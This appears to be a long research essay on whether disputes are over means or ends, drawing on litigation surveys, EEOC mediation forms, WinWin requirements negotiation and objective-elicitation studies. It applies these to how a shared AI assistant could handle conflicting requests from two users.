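For *Negotiation Methods and Litigation Settlement Methods in New Jersey*, Heumann and Hyman (1997) sent questionnaires to about 2,600 lawyers with civil cases listed for trial in the autumn of 1990, and 515 replied. They also interviewed 78 lawyers and watched 71 settlement conferences. The questionnaire described two ways of negotiating. In positional bargaining, the two sides make demands and trade concessions until they agree or give up. In problem-solving, they discuss what each side needs and look for new proposals that both think will meet those needs. These proposals might involve exchanging goods or services as well as money, or fitting the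 terms of payment to the people involved.

On average, the lawyers estimated that 71% of cases settled entirely or almost entirely through positional bargaining and 16% through problem-solving, and that another 17% involved both methods. (The figures total slightly more than 100% because they are averages of separate answers.) About 15% of the lawyers said that problem-solving never happened. Heumann and Hyman caution that some of them may have been repeating what everyone in the profession believes rather than reporting their own cases.

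A positional settlement can leave both sides knowing nothing about each other's goals. An insurance company's lawyer described a claimant who demanded $750,000. The insurer was willing to pay up to $500,000, but its lawyer first offered $200,000. He then asked the claimant's lawyer what he really needed, and the answer was again $750,000. Asked a second time, the claimant's lawyer said the minimum was $500,000. The insurer had been ready to pay that amount but now refused, reasoning that "if he says half a million, he'll take less". It paid the $500,000 after its lawyer went to the company's president. Follett saw the same problem in the Massachusetts wage dispute, but in this case telling the truth also made agreement harder.

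More than 16% of these disputes may have had a solution that met both sides' needs. The lawyers seem to have thought there was room for more problem-solving, since 61% wanted to see more of it and only 4% wanted less. Heumann and Hyman tried to explain why lawyers, who control how they negotiate, keep using a method that so many of them want to use less.

Hard bargaining may drive out problem-solving, because a lawyer who talks openly about needs is at a disadvantage against one who doesn't. Heumann and Hyman test this with a thought experiment. In it, 60 of 100 lawyers prefer problem-solving but use it only with each other, and switch to positional bargaining against the other 40. Each of the 60 would then use problem-solving in about 60% of their negotiations. The lawyers surveyed put the real figure at about 30%, counting mixed cases, so Heumann and Hyman also point to habit, a limited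 vocabulary for talking about needs, and the time and expense of changing established practice.

Their arithmetic doesn't support this as well as they think. The survey figures are averages across all the lawyers who replied. In the thought experiment, the average across all 100 lawyers would be about 36%, because the other 40 would never see any problem-solving. Hard bargaining alone could therefore account for an average of around 30%. The better evidence for habit is Heumann and Hyman's remark that many of the lawyers who preferred problem-solving saw much less of it than 60%.

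On either explanation, the method depends heavily on the negotiators, so the survey can't separate disputes with no possible joint plan from those where nobody looked for one. The mix of cases also matters, because most of the lawyers' work was personal injury, where a claimant and an insurance company may never deal with each other again. Heumann and Hyman left out divorces, where the parties often have to live with the result, as two people on a software team do.

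### Mediation at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission

A mediator's work is closer to a shared assistant's, because a mediator hears both sides and represents neither. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles charges of discrimination at work, offers mediation between the person who brings a charge and the employer. In *The EEOC Mediation Program*, McDermott, Obar and colleagues (2001) analysed 2,062 forms that mediators filled in at the end of their sessions between March and July 2000. Nearly all the sessions were first sessions, and they lasted a little under four hours on average. The parties resolved the dispute in 60% of the sessions.

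The forms asked mediators what the turning point had been. They answered in their own words and could name more than one, and McDermott and colleagues sorted the answers into categories. Some of the categories are:

| Turning point | Share of the 1,223 resolved cases |
|---|---|
| Information obtained at the mediation | 43.7% |
| Openness to compromise and resolution | 25.9% |
| More money or other benefits | 4.7% |
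| Employer met all demands | 3.4% |
| Recognition of what it would cost not to settle | 2.2% |
| Shift from positions to interests | 0.8% |

In the largest category, which looks like the facts step of the ordered test, somebody changed their demands or behaviour because of something they learned during the session. McDermott and colleagues found that employees did so more often than employers. They suggest this is because employers often hold information that affects whether an employee believes there was any discrimination. If a woman thinks her manager passed her over because of her age, and then sees that the person who got the job had a qualification the post required, she may no longer want to pursue the charge. In that case, a difference in belief was causing the conflict.

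But new information can also end a dispute by showing one side how weak its case is. An employee who learns that a key witness won't support her may accept a smaller payment, even though she still wants what she wanted before. The mediators said they often worked this way. They credited "reality checking", which means comparing what a party hopes for with what it can realistically expect, with helping to settle 27% of resolved cases, more than any other behaviour. The category for new information does not separate people who changed their minds about the facts from people who changed their minds about their chances.

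Mediators named a shift from positions to interests in only 10 cases. This is weaker evidence against Follett's idea than it appears, because a mediator who had the parties talking about their needs from the start would have had no shift to report. McDermott and colleagues also recorded some of the same work in a separate category for reframing and probing questions, which covers another 4% of resolved cases. Still, the low count is a reason not to assume that mediated settlements usually come from someone discovering the real demand.

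Mediators named what McDermott and colleagues call positional conduct as the main barrier in 65% of the 811 unresolved cases. This category includes unrealistic demands, refusing to settle without reinstatement, and not knowing what one wanted. In some cases the employer refused to pay any money, and in 3% it would not offer anything at all. Other barriers had little to do with what either side wanted. In 4% of cases, the main barrier was that the employer's representative lacked the authority to agree to a deal, and in another 3% the session ran out of time.

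Positional cases are not necessarily terminal conflicts, because the label "positional" describes how people behaved, not why. Mediators would describe an employee who insists on getting her job back as rigid whether she needs the salary or wants that particular job as proof that she was right. A similar job elsewhere could satisfy her in the first case, but only her old job would in the second.

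### Why people settle when their ends conflict

The 60% settlement rate doesn't show how many disputes were over means. To settle, each side only has to prefer the deal to what would happen without it. Suppose an employee wants a public ruling that her employer discriminated against her, the employer wants a public ruling that it did not, and each cares about this for its own sake. Winning is worth 10 to either side and losing is worth 0. Each thinks it has an even chance, and fighting the case would take 3 from each. Going ahead is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 3, or 2, to each. A confidential agreement that leaves the question open is worth 3 to each, because it spares them the fight, so both sign.

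That agreement scores 0.3 on the scale used earlier, well below the 0.5 that a free coin toss could have given them. The mediator would record a resolution even though the two sides still want opposite rulings. Higher legal costs would make such settlements more common without making anyone's goals more compatible.

McDermott and colleagues' forms contain some signs of people giving in. Mediators said that an employee's need for closure helped to resolve 7% of the settled cases. McDermott and colleagues connect this need with fatigue and a wish to move on, possibly regardless of the quality of the outcome, and they worry that it could stop people from vindicating their legal rights. Employers sometimes settled to avoid an EEOC investigation. In a few cases the turning point was a strong desire to leave the session, for reasons such as bad weather or another meeting. These counts probably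 understate how often people gave in, since someone who settles out of weakness has little reason to tell the mediator.

People sometimes settle even when they would do better to walk away. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* describes two experiments in which negotiators discussed a property sale, with interests so misaligned that the best result for both sides was no deal. Teams of two or three were significantly more likely than lone negotiators to break off the talks. *The agreement bias in negotiation* reports that a single teammate was enough to make a difference, and gives faulty judgement as one possible explanation for the bad deals. An assistant that treats any agreement between its users as proof that their joint plan is good would make the same mistake on their behalf.

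A failure to settle is just as ambiguous, since Ana and Ben could argue about dates for an hour and give up without thinking of the private build. Some of the EEOC's 811 unresolved cases may have ended the same way.

### Disputes over policy

Governments can miss a shared interest too. *Most Common Pie-Expanding Errors*, from the textbook *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, calls this false conflict and cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and a strike at the Dow Chemical Company. In the missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to restrain Cuba from provocative behaviour and limit China's involvement, but the United States did not know that the Soviet Union wanted this. Such cases show that people can overlook common ground even when a great deal depends on it, but textbook writers choose examples to illustrate a point, so these cases don't show how often this happens.

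The missile crisis also shows why a large dispute may not have a single classification. The two governments agreed about restraining Cuba but disagreed about the missiles. Counting the whole crisis as instrumental or terminal would obscure this difference, and an assistant that put one label on a long quarrel between two users would make the same mistake. It makes more sense to apply the test to each issue separately.

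To find out how much of voters' disagreement over a tax comes from differences in belief, a researcher would have to measure what they think the tax does separately from whether they think it is fair. Comparing the answers would not be enough, because someone who finds the tax unfair may for that reason come to believe that it harms the economy. The belief would then seem to explain a disagreement that came from values. The facts step is a better test because it checks whether new information changes voters' views of the tax. The EEOC mediators saw something similar when parties changed their demands after learning new facts, but those parties were bargaining, and some were only adjusting to what they could get. A voter who learns what a tax would cost has no settlement to accept, so the mediation figures can't substitute for figures about policy disputes.

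### What range the evidence allows

The New Jersey cases provide the most useful figure for a lower estimate. If the lawyers' recollections are about right, roughly a sixth of settled cases ended with proposals that both sides thought met their needs, or about a third if the mixed cases count as well. In the EEOC cases, the share depends on how much new information should count. Counting only the 10 cases with a recorded shift to interests gives 0.5% of all the sessions with a known result. Including every case in which information was a turning point gives 26%, but this assumes that all of them were differences in belief, and some of those people had only learned that their case was weak.

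There is no comparable figure for an upper estimate. Any case that lawyers settled by trading numbers, or that mediators failed to resolve, might have had a joint plan that nobody looked for. On this evidence, instrumental conflicts could be anything from a modest minority of disputes to a large majority. Resource conflicts add to the uncertainty. Many claims for money would disappear if there were enough for everyone, which makes them instrumental by the definition used for Ana and Ben's test server, but neither the lawyers nor the mediators could supply the money.

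The way disputes reach lawyers and mediators biases these figures in both directions. People usually try to sort things out before they hire a lawyer or file a charge, and they are most likely to settle the disputes that have an obvious joint plan. Lawyers therefore see the harder disputes, which makes compatible goals look rarer than they are. Mediation under the EEOC is voluntary, so it attracts parties who are at least willing to talk, and this probably makes agreement look easier than it would be for all charges. Only about one in five of the New Jersey lawyers answered the questionnaire. Heumann and Hyman acknowledge that lawyers interested in problem-solving may have been keener to reply, but they doubt this made much difference, since the relevant questions came near the end of an eight-page form.

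A shared assistant receives requests much earlier than a lawyer does, often before the users know that they disagree. Ana and Ben might have thought of the private build themselves over lunch. No lawyer or mediator would then have heard of their conflict, but the assistant would already have received both messages. The assistant should therefore see more of the easy cases. Its users also tend to work or live together, which gives them common goals but also servers, budgets and credit to compete for.

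## Evidence from software requirements

Requirements engineering is the work of settling what a software system must do before anyone builds it. The future users, the customer paying for the system and the developers who build and maintain it usually want different things, but they will all get the same system. No other established field is as close to the position of a shared assistant. Requirements engineers hear from people early, as the assistant does. Unlike mediators, who have finished once both sides sign an agreement, they also have to help turn the agreement into something that works.

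*Requirements Interaction Management*, by Robinson, Pawlowski and Volkov, gives the example of one stakeholder who wants an open-source communication protocol and another who wants a proprietary one. Both have named a means, and the engineer doesn't yet know what either hopes to gain from it. Robinson and colleagues treat such inconsistencies as useful information because they often reflect inconsistent needs that developers have to know about. In *Handling Conflict Between Domain Descriptions With Computer-Supported Negotiation*, Easterbrook (1991) complained that the usual methods hid these inconsistencies by requiring a single consistent specification. Its writer would often adopt one person's view and leave out the others, and the misunderstanding would carry on into design and implementation. An assistant makes the same mistake if it reads Ana's and Ben's messages and acts on one of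 them without mentioning the conflict.

### The WinWin method

In the 1990s Barry Boehm and his colleagues at the University of Southern California developed WinWin, a program in which stakeholders negotiate the requirements for a system. Boehm had previously managed a $100 million defence research programme through monthly meetings of contractors, military users and officials. Boehm (2000) recalls in *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* that each meeting ended in an agreement that seemed like progress, but much of that progress was lost by the next meeting because people had gone home and reinterpreted what they had agreed. The group needed six months to reach a shared vision.

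Boehm and Kitapci, in *The WinWin Approach*, set out the procedure, which draws on *Getting to Yes*:

1. Stakeholders enter their win conditions, the objectives and constraints that the system has to meet for them.
2. A win condition that everyone accepts becomes an agreement.
3. If someone objects to a win condition, the stakeholders record the conflict as an issue.
4. They propose options for resolving the issue and compare the trade-offs.
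5. An option that everyone accepts becomes an agreement.
6. The negotiation is over when agreements cover every win condition and no issue is open. Boehm and Kitapci call this state the WinWin equilibrium.

A new issue at any point ends the equilibrium and restarts the search for options. If some issues have no solution, the stakeholders can agree to disband the project. Boehm and Kitapci think it is much better to do this before building the system than afterwards.

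In EasyWinWin, a later version, stakeholders revise a shared outline of the topics to negotiate and then brainstorm anonymously for half an hour to an hour. Boehm reports that the brainstorming brings out interests people might be reluctant to put their names to, which partly addresses Follett's worry about concealed motives. The group also writes a glossary of important terms and votes on how much each win condition matters and how hard it would be to implement.

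Boehm and Kitapci give two examples of issues. In the first, one stakeholder needs the system to run on Windows and another needs it to run on UNIX. The developers can write it for the Java Virtual Machine, which runs on both. The second comes from a project to replace a university department's paper timecards. Some people wanted employees to clock in by swiping a card, but an administrator pointed out that this meant buying and integrating extra hardware on a limited budget. The group settled on a web page for the first version and left card readers for a later one. Under the ordered test, the first issue is a missing option and the second is a resource conflict, since nobody objected to card readers themselves.

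WinWin's equilibrium test checks only that people have consented, which is a weakness if an assistant copies it. A win condition can be a stated aim, such as "run on Windows", or an underlying goal, such as simpler data collection, and the test treats the two alike. Boehm and Kitapci say that a mutually satisfactory result generally doesn't give people everything they want. Ana and Ben could enter "release on Friday" and "release on Monday" as their win conditions, accept a release on Saturday night and reach equilibrium, even though that release would meet neither of their needs. An assistant that borrowed the test would have to check that the agreements cover the users' underlying goals as well as their requests.

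The method's records are useful in their own right. In another of Boehm and Kitapci's examples, a developer wants to save time by reusing an existing planning module, the maintainer objects that the module would be risky and expensive to maintain, and the group drops the idea. Later the project falls behind schedule, and a new manager proposes reusing the same module. Because the group recorded its reason, the developers can check whether the objection still holds instead of repeating the argument or the mistake. A shared assistant that records why it settled a conflict between users will be able to make the same check if the conflict comes up again.

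### What the negotiation logs showed

The richest data come from projects for USC's library. In the autumn of 1996, fifteen student teams, most with six members, negotiated the requirements for archives of medieval manuscripts, student films, stereoscopic slides and other material that librarians wanted to put online. The negotiation software recorded every win condition, issue, option and agreement. In *Software requirements negotiation*, Boehm and Egyed (1998) found that most win conditions were never part of an issue. Boehm adds that most issues were unconnected to other issues and easy to resolve. The research group concluded that negotiation software should handle simple relationships at least as well as complicated ones.

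"Most" means more than half, and it is hard to get a more exact figure from the typical totals for later negotiations. Boehm and Kitapci say that ten or more stakeholders using EasyWinWin usually produce over 100 win conditions, 50 issues, 50 options and 100 agreements. With 100 win conditions and 50 issues, half the win conditions would be in dispute if each issue concerned a different one, all of them if each issue set a separate pair against each other, and hardly any if many issues concerned the same few. The number of options is more informative, because roughly one option per issue suggests that groups often took the first workable idea. That fits with the issues being easy, but it also means that groups could have missed a better plan.

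These figures describe how often requests clash, not how many of the clashes are over means. Issues that were easy to resolve might have been conflicts over means, but an issue is also easy to resolve when one person doesn't care much and gives in.

The number of issues also differs from the number of clashes between people. Stakeholders raise issues about risks and uncertainties too, so some issues involve no disagreement. The count also leaves out clashes that nobody noticed.

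It matters even more that students negotiated on the librarians' behalf. The librarians did not enter their own win conditions, because the organisers did not want to disrupt the library's work. Instead, two students on each team were to represent the users' concerns, two the customer's and two the developers'. Six people who share a deadline and a graded project have good reasons to agree, and a student speaking for a librarian gives up the librarian's wishes more readily than the librarian would. The teams did consult real clients, but this arrangement partly explains the low rate of dispute.

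In *Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns*, Egyed and Boehm (1999) compared 14 of these teams with 23 teams that had negotiated the requirements for an imaginary library system the year before. *Analysis of system requirements negotiation behavior patterns* reports that the organisers of the earlier exercise gave each team suggested goals and options to start from and encouraged it to add more.

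| | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 23 | 14 |
| Members per team | 3 | 6 |
| System | Imaginary | For real librarians |
| Time needed to resolve conflicts and find options | Less | More |
| Win conditions, issues and other records | Fewer, with more links between them | More, with fewer links between them |

The realistic projects took longer, but their teams were also twice as large. A team of three has three pairs of people who can disagree, and a team of six has fifteen, so some of the extra time may have come from the number of negotiators rather than from having real clients. The organisers had also supplied the 1995 teams with some options, which gave them a head start. Egyed and Boehm interpreted the looser links between records in 1996 as a sign that teams divided the problem into parts and settled each part separately.

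In both years, users and customers contributed most when the teams were identifying goals, and developers contributed more to identifying conflicts and options. That makes sense, because a person who knows how the system works can see which wishes interfere with each other and what else would satisfy them. Ana and Ben may not know that their software allows private builds. The assistant that publishes the software knows this, so it would have to take the developer's role in identifying conflicts and options.

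Everyone in these negotiations had already agreed to build something together. Someone like the Ben who wants the client deal to fail would probably not attend a meeting about how to make it succeed, or would not say why he had come. USC's logs therefore leave out some of the disputes most likely to be terminal. Readers also can't tell which of the remaining disputes are terminal, because the logs record people's objections and agreements but not what would have changed their minds. In the following term, when the organisers merged some of the teams, the instructors had to persuade students in two cases to join different teams because they kept fighting about whose architecture was better. A log of such a fight would show the two designs, but not whether each student wanted the library to have the better system or wanted to have been right.

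### When the librarians saw the prototype

In the first year the teams negotiated before building a prototype. Boehm writes that once the librarians saw one, they wanted to redo all the negotiations. A case study in the same report gives a milder account, in which the prototypes unsettled some of the agreements. Software engineers call this IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it".

The librarians had taken reasonable care over what they wanted, but they had agreed to descriptions of systems unlike any they had used, and the prototypes changed their idea of what was possible. One librarian had asked for help with company data from a government website, whose tables lost their formatting when downloaded. The students gave her a single site that brought together several kinds of business information, and she praised them for looking beyond the problem she had set. She had asked for tidy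 tables in order to make the data usable for the library's researchers, and the new site met that goal better than fixing the tables alone would have.

Dewey's man shopping for a suit had the same experience, but here a whole group of clients had it at once. It weakens any agreement based on a description. If Ana and Ben both accept "a private build" in a chat message, each may be picturing something different, so the assistant should create the build and let them open it. Software teams in the 1990s needed weeks to make a prototype, but an assistant that can make one in minutes has little reason to collect firm agreements first.

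The next year's teams built prototypes while they negotiated. Fewer requirements broke down late in the projects, and clients rated the results 4.7 out of 5, up from 4.3 in the first year. (A table elsewhere in Boehm's report shows a rise from 4.46 to 4.67.) The organisers had also added training and review boards and cut the paperwork, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prototypes alone.

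Problems also appeared after delivery. Students went on to build six of the first-year systems, and the librarians liked five enough to want to adopt or extend them, but the library put only the student film archive into use because no other system had enough money, staff and equipment to keep it running. The negotiators had agreed on what the systems should do without getting anyone to commit to maintaining them, and the organisers made that commitment their main criterion for choosing projects the following year. A joint plan can likewise satisfy everyone who asked for it and still fail because it depends on someone outside the conversation to carry it out.

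### Clashes of meaning and clashes of means

Easterbrook borrows two cases from organisational psychology that seem alike at first. In one, a newly elected city manager promised an immediate improvement in rubbish collection, and several months later the citizens complained that nothing had improved. They had expected more frequent collections, but the manager had meant earlier, quieter and more economical ones. In the other, a manager wanted staff to use a new form for their weekly reports because the old one left out information the manager needed. The staff preferred the old form because they felt they had no time to complete the new one.

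The citizens and the city manager had used the same words for different things, so for months neither side saw a conflict. Sharing the facts would have exposed this clash of meanings, but a resource conflict might have replaced it, because more frequent collection costs money and the manager wanted to save money. Asking early what "improved" meant could have let them argue about money before the promise rather than after the complaints.

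The dispute over the form is a conflict over means, and everyone involved could see it from the start. The staff cared about their time and the manager about the missing information, but neither cared about the form itself. The staff could keep the old form and add only the entries the manager needed. A shared assistant with access to the team's records might fill in those entries, which would take even less of the staff's time. If the manager needed facts that only the staff could supply, and they had no time to supply them, the two sides would have a resource conflict.

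Easterbrook distinguishes conflict between people from inconsistency between their statements, since either can occur without the other. Two experts who describe the same process in different styles may seem to contradict each other even though they agree completely. The organisational psychologist Stephen Robbins uses the term "pseudo-conflicts" for clashes that come from poor communication.

Easterbrook also cites the psychologist Morton Deutsch's list of what people fight about: control over resources, preferences and nuisances, values, beliefs, and the relationship between the parties. Most of these fit easily into the four sources of a clash in the ordered test, but the relationship is harder to place. Suppose Ben objects to a Friday release mainly because Ana ordered it without consulting him. More facts about the software wouldn't help, and neither would a private build if Ana ordered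 that without consulting him too. His payoff depends on who decides as well as on what happens, so the assistant would have to treat how a decision is made as part of the plan.

### Conflict and divergence

Goals can also be compatible most of the time and incompatible only in particular circumstances. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, call this a divergence and describe it as a weaker but frequent form of conflict. They work with goal models, in which engineers record a system's goals, link each goal to the reasons for it and the means of achieving it, and state the goals precisely enough to reason about them using logic.

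Using the notation of Robinson and colleagues, two goals G₁ and G₂ diverge if

G₁, G₂, B ⊨ False

⊨ means "logically implies", so the line means that the two goals and the boundary condition B can't all hold together. B must be possible, and each goal must be achievable on its own. In an outright conflict, the goals contradict each other even without a boundary condition.

Ana and Ben's private build contains a divergence. Ana's goal (G₁) is that her client can open the new version all weekend, and Ben's (G₂) is that no paying customer can open untested code before Monday. Both goals can be met as long as the client hasn't bought anything. But if the client signs a contract on Saturday afternoon (B), the client becomes a paying customer with untested code, and the assistant must either fail Ben by leaving the build open or fail Ana by closing it. Ana is giving the demonstration to win that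 contract, so the better it goes, the more likely the two goals are to conflict. The assistant could avoid this by asking beforehand whether a contract signed on Saturday could take effect on Monday.

Two requirements can be called a "divergence" whether they are likely or unlikely to conflict. Robinson and colleagues discuss a program that schedules meetings. One requirement is that the person calling a meeting learns when the participants are free, which makes planning easier. Another is that this person never learns it, which protects privacy. The boundary condition is that at some point somebody receives an invitation. This is only a divergence by definition, because a scheduler that nobody uses satisfies both requirements, but in practice they conflict the first time anyone uses the program. Robinson and colleagues therefore advise engineers to ask how likely the boundary condition is,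 and to postpone the analysis if the condition is unlikely.

One way to resolve the clash is to let the program see when people are free but tell the organiser only the time of the meeting. A shared assistant can do this without new software, since it already talks to each user separately. Robinson and colleagues warn that assigning a task to the program may be wishful thinking if no program can do it. On Muses-Bench, the best model arranged about four meetings in five, so this task is feasible but still difficult.

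Robinson and colleagues also describe a fatal accident. The designers of the Airbus A320 wanted to stop pilots from braking by accident in the air, so the software required the wheels to detect the full weight of the aircraft first. When a Lufthansa pilot landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in high winds, the system did not detect the weight. The spoilers, brakes and reverse thrust stayed off for up to nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an earth bank, causing deaths and injuries. The goal of preventing braking in the air is compatible with braking on the ground, but the designers had replaced that goal with a rule about weight on the wheels, and in that weather the rule prevented braking on the ground. An assistant takes the same kind of risk if it turns Ben's wish for a safe weekend into a ban on all releases until Monday. If a security hole appeared on Saturday,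 the ban would block the repair that his customers need.

### Finding conflicts automatically

Engineers have long used software to check specifications for contradictions. Robinson and colleagues report that such tools did well at modelling systems and generating code but less well at analysing requirements, which involves more than checking whether descriptions are consistent. Language models can compare requests in ordinary words without anyone translating them into logic, but the difficulty that Easterbrook identified remains. A model that looks for contradictions in the wording would miss the conflict between a city manager who promises better rubbish collection and citizens who want it, and would report one between the manager who wants the new form and the staff who want the old one, although their needs are compatible. To get both cases right, the model needs information about what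 each person means and why they are asking, which people often leave out.

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when few of the pairs it compares conflict. A hundred win conditions make 4,950 pairs. Suppose that 50 of those pairs conflict, and that a model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will raise 45 correct alarms and 245 false ones, so about 16% of its alarms will be right. A user who had to answer a question about each alarm would soon stop reading the questions. Discarding the alarms the model is least sure of helps only if its confidence tracks its accuracy, which was not the case for the models in Li and colleagues' experiment.

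WinWin offers a partial remedy because its users sort win conditions by topic. If the hundred fall evenly into ten topics and the model compares only those within the same topic, it has 450 pairs to check. If all 50 conflicts lie within topics, the same error rates give 45 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so about 69% of the alarms are correct. But conflicts often cross topics. In the timecard project, the card reader fell under user interfaces and the budget under project constraints, so a model that compared requests only within topics would have missed the conflict between them.

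## Asking users what their requests are for

The simplest way to find out why someone wants something is to ask. For Ana and Ben, one question each would be enough to lead the assistant to the private build. Finding out is harder when people forget part of what they want, or make up a reason because someone has asked for one.

### Asking why and asking how

Market researchers use a technique called laddering, in which an interviewer asks "Why does that matter to you?" and then asks the same question about the answer. Ana's answers might lead from the demonstration to the client's signature and then to the team's budget.

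The further the assistant traces the purpose behind a request, the more plans it can consider. A private build would also give Ana her demonstration, a discount might also persuade the client to sign, and a different client might also save the budget. But the plans also become less certain to work and further from anything Ana asked for.

Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) describes how requirements engineers build goal models by asking why someone wants a goal, which leads to a more abstract one, and how the system could achieve it, which leads to more concrete ones. One of its examples is the control system for San Francisco's BART trains, where each train has to stay far enough behind the one in front to avoid hitting it if it stops suddenly. Asking why leads to the goal of avoiding collisions. The engineers also ask how to keep that distance, and they keep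 breaking the answers into smaller goals until a single person, device or piece of software can be responsible for each one.

Some goals in the model need all of their subgoals, while others need only one of several alternatives. An assistant should look for joint plans among the alternatives. Ana can show her client a working version through a public release or a private build. The private build needs all of its subgoals, so someone has to make the build, restrict who can open it and send the client a link. If nobody on the team can restrict access, the assistant will find out by asking how the private build would be done, before Ana promises her client anything.

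Asking why can also show that a request would not achieve its purpose. The BART documents required that trains not enter a closed gate. This was meant to keep them off any track switch in the wrong position, but it works only if the gate is closed whenever the switch is wrongly set. Van Lamsweerde found this second requirement by starting from the reason for the first and working out what else it required. Ben's request could have a similar gap. Suppose some paying customers automatically receive test versions as soon as the team makes them. Waiting until Monday for the public release would not protect those customers, and the assistant could notice this only if it knew why Ben wanted to wait.

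### Keeney's two kinds of objective

In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney writes that people usually approach decisions backwards, listing the alternatives before they consider what they want. People who draw up air pollution standards, for example, have usually focused on the amount of each pollutant in the air. If they asked the people affected what mattered to them, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

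Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which are ends in themselves for the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve other objectives. A summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* explains that an end in one decision can be a means in another, so a fundamental objective doesn't have to be a terminal goal. For example, the demonstration is an end when Ana is deciding how to release the software, but a means when her manager is deciding how to win the client.

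According to the same summary, the options under consideration should include everything the decision-maker could do to affect the fundamental objective. This gives the assistant a reason to stop asking what a request is for before the goals become too broad. If the assistant treated the team's budget as Ana's fundamental objective, it would have to consider every way of protecting the budget, most of which have nothing to do with her request.

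Only fundamental objectives should count when comparing plans. An article on asset management in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, gives the example of a pipeline. Preventing accidents matters because accidents kill people and damage the environment, so an analyst who gave points for both fewer accidents and fewer deaths would count the same benefit twice. The assistant would make the same mistake if it gave a plan 10 points for a working demonstration and another 10 for a Friday release. The public release would get 20 points and the private build 10, even though both provide the demonstration, which was Ana's only reason for wanting a Friday release.

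Two more questions are useful when "why" and "how" don't settle what someone means. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists them among four that Clemen and Reilly recommend for decision analysis. The first is "What do you mean by that?" If Ben calls code untested, he might mean that nobody has run the automatic checks, which the assistant could do by Friday, or that no outsider has tried it. The second is "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" A weekend without crashes is part of a reliable service rather than a way of getting one, so asking Ben why he wants it may only puzzle him.

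### The goals people leave out

All of these questions start from something the user has mentioned. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how many of their own objectives people leave out. Business students listed every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. They then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about 30 and matched these to their own lists. Any ticked objective without a match counted as missed.

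| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students had missed objectives that mattered to them. The executive students ranked their ten most important objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% of them had not listed the objective they now ranked first. The internship students were making their decision at the time and had a week to think about it. On average, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

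It is harder to say how many separate goals the students forgot, because Bond and colleagues did not separate means from fundamental objectives. The internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". A student who had written down only the job offers could tick the resume as a missed goal, even though a better resume is mainly a way to get job offers. A master list can also suggest goals that a person would not otherwise care about. On the other hand, Bond and colleagues thought that students matched the two lists too generously. One student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts.

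The wording of a follow-up question makes a large difference to how many objectives people add. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 295 students listed their objectives for an internship and then had a chance to add more. Students simply asked to review their lists and add anything missing added an average of 0.55 objectives, and only 20% added any. Others first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, and that the ones they miss are just as important. They added 2.77 on average, and 88% added at least one. Students asked for at least nine more added an average of 4.87. Students rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones.

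Instead of asking Ana "Anything else?", the assistant should therefore tell her that most people leave out about half of what matters to them, and then ask what else the release has to do for her. It can also show her the private build and ask what is wrong with it, since Keeney recommends using the pros and cons of particular options to identify further objectives. Ana might then remember that her client has to show the software to a colleague on Sunday, so two people would need access.

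Giving examples did not help. In another of the 2010 experiments, students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own missed 10.8 objectives, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. Bond and colleagues suggest the examples may have anchored people's thinking. For similar reasons, they recommend that members of a group list their objectives separately before discussing them. A shared assistant can easily ask each user separately, and it should ask Ben why he wants to wait before it mentions crashes or Ana's demonstration.

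### A chatbot that interviews people about their values

The most ambitious attempt to have a language model ask these questions is Moral Graph Elicitation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used it to find out which values should guide ChatGPT's answers to contentious questions. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. The third is a request to describe the weapons the January 6 rioters used.

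A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant to elicit their values. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with a close friend. They need a place that is open, and they want one that allows an intimate conversation. Both are criteria, but only the second counts as a value, because it expresses something they cherish.

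Few people describe their values this way without help, so the chatbot has several strategies. It usually starts by asking what the person pays attention to when making similar choices. If they reply with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask for a story about a time they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for doing so. The chatbot then checks that the criteria it has collected are not merely instrumental to the person.

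The result is a values card, which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to pay attention to. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, ChatGPT should look for signs of genuine curiosity and for chances to guide users towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and the system merged cards that expressed the same value. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

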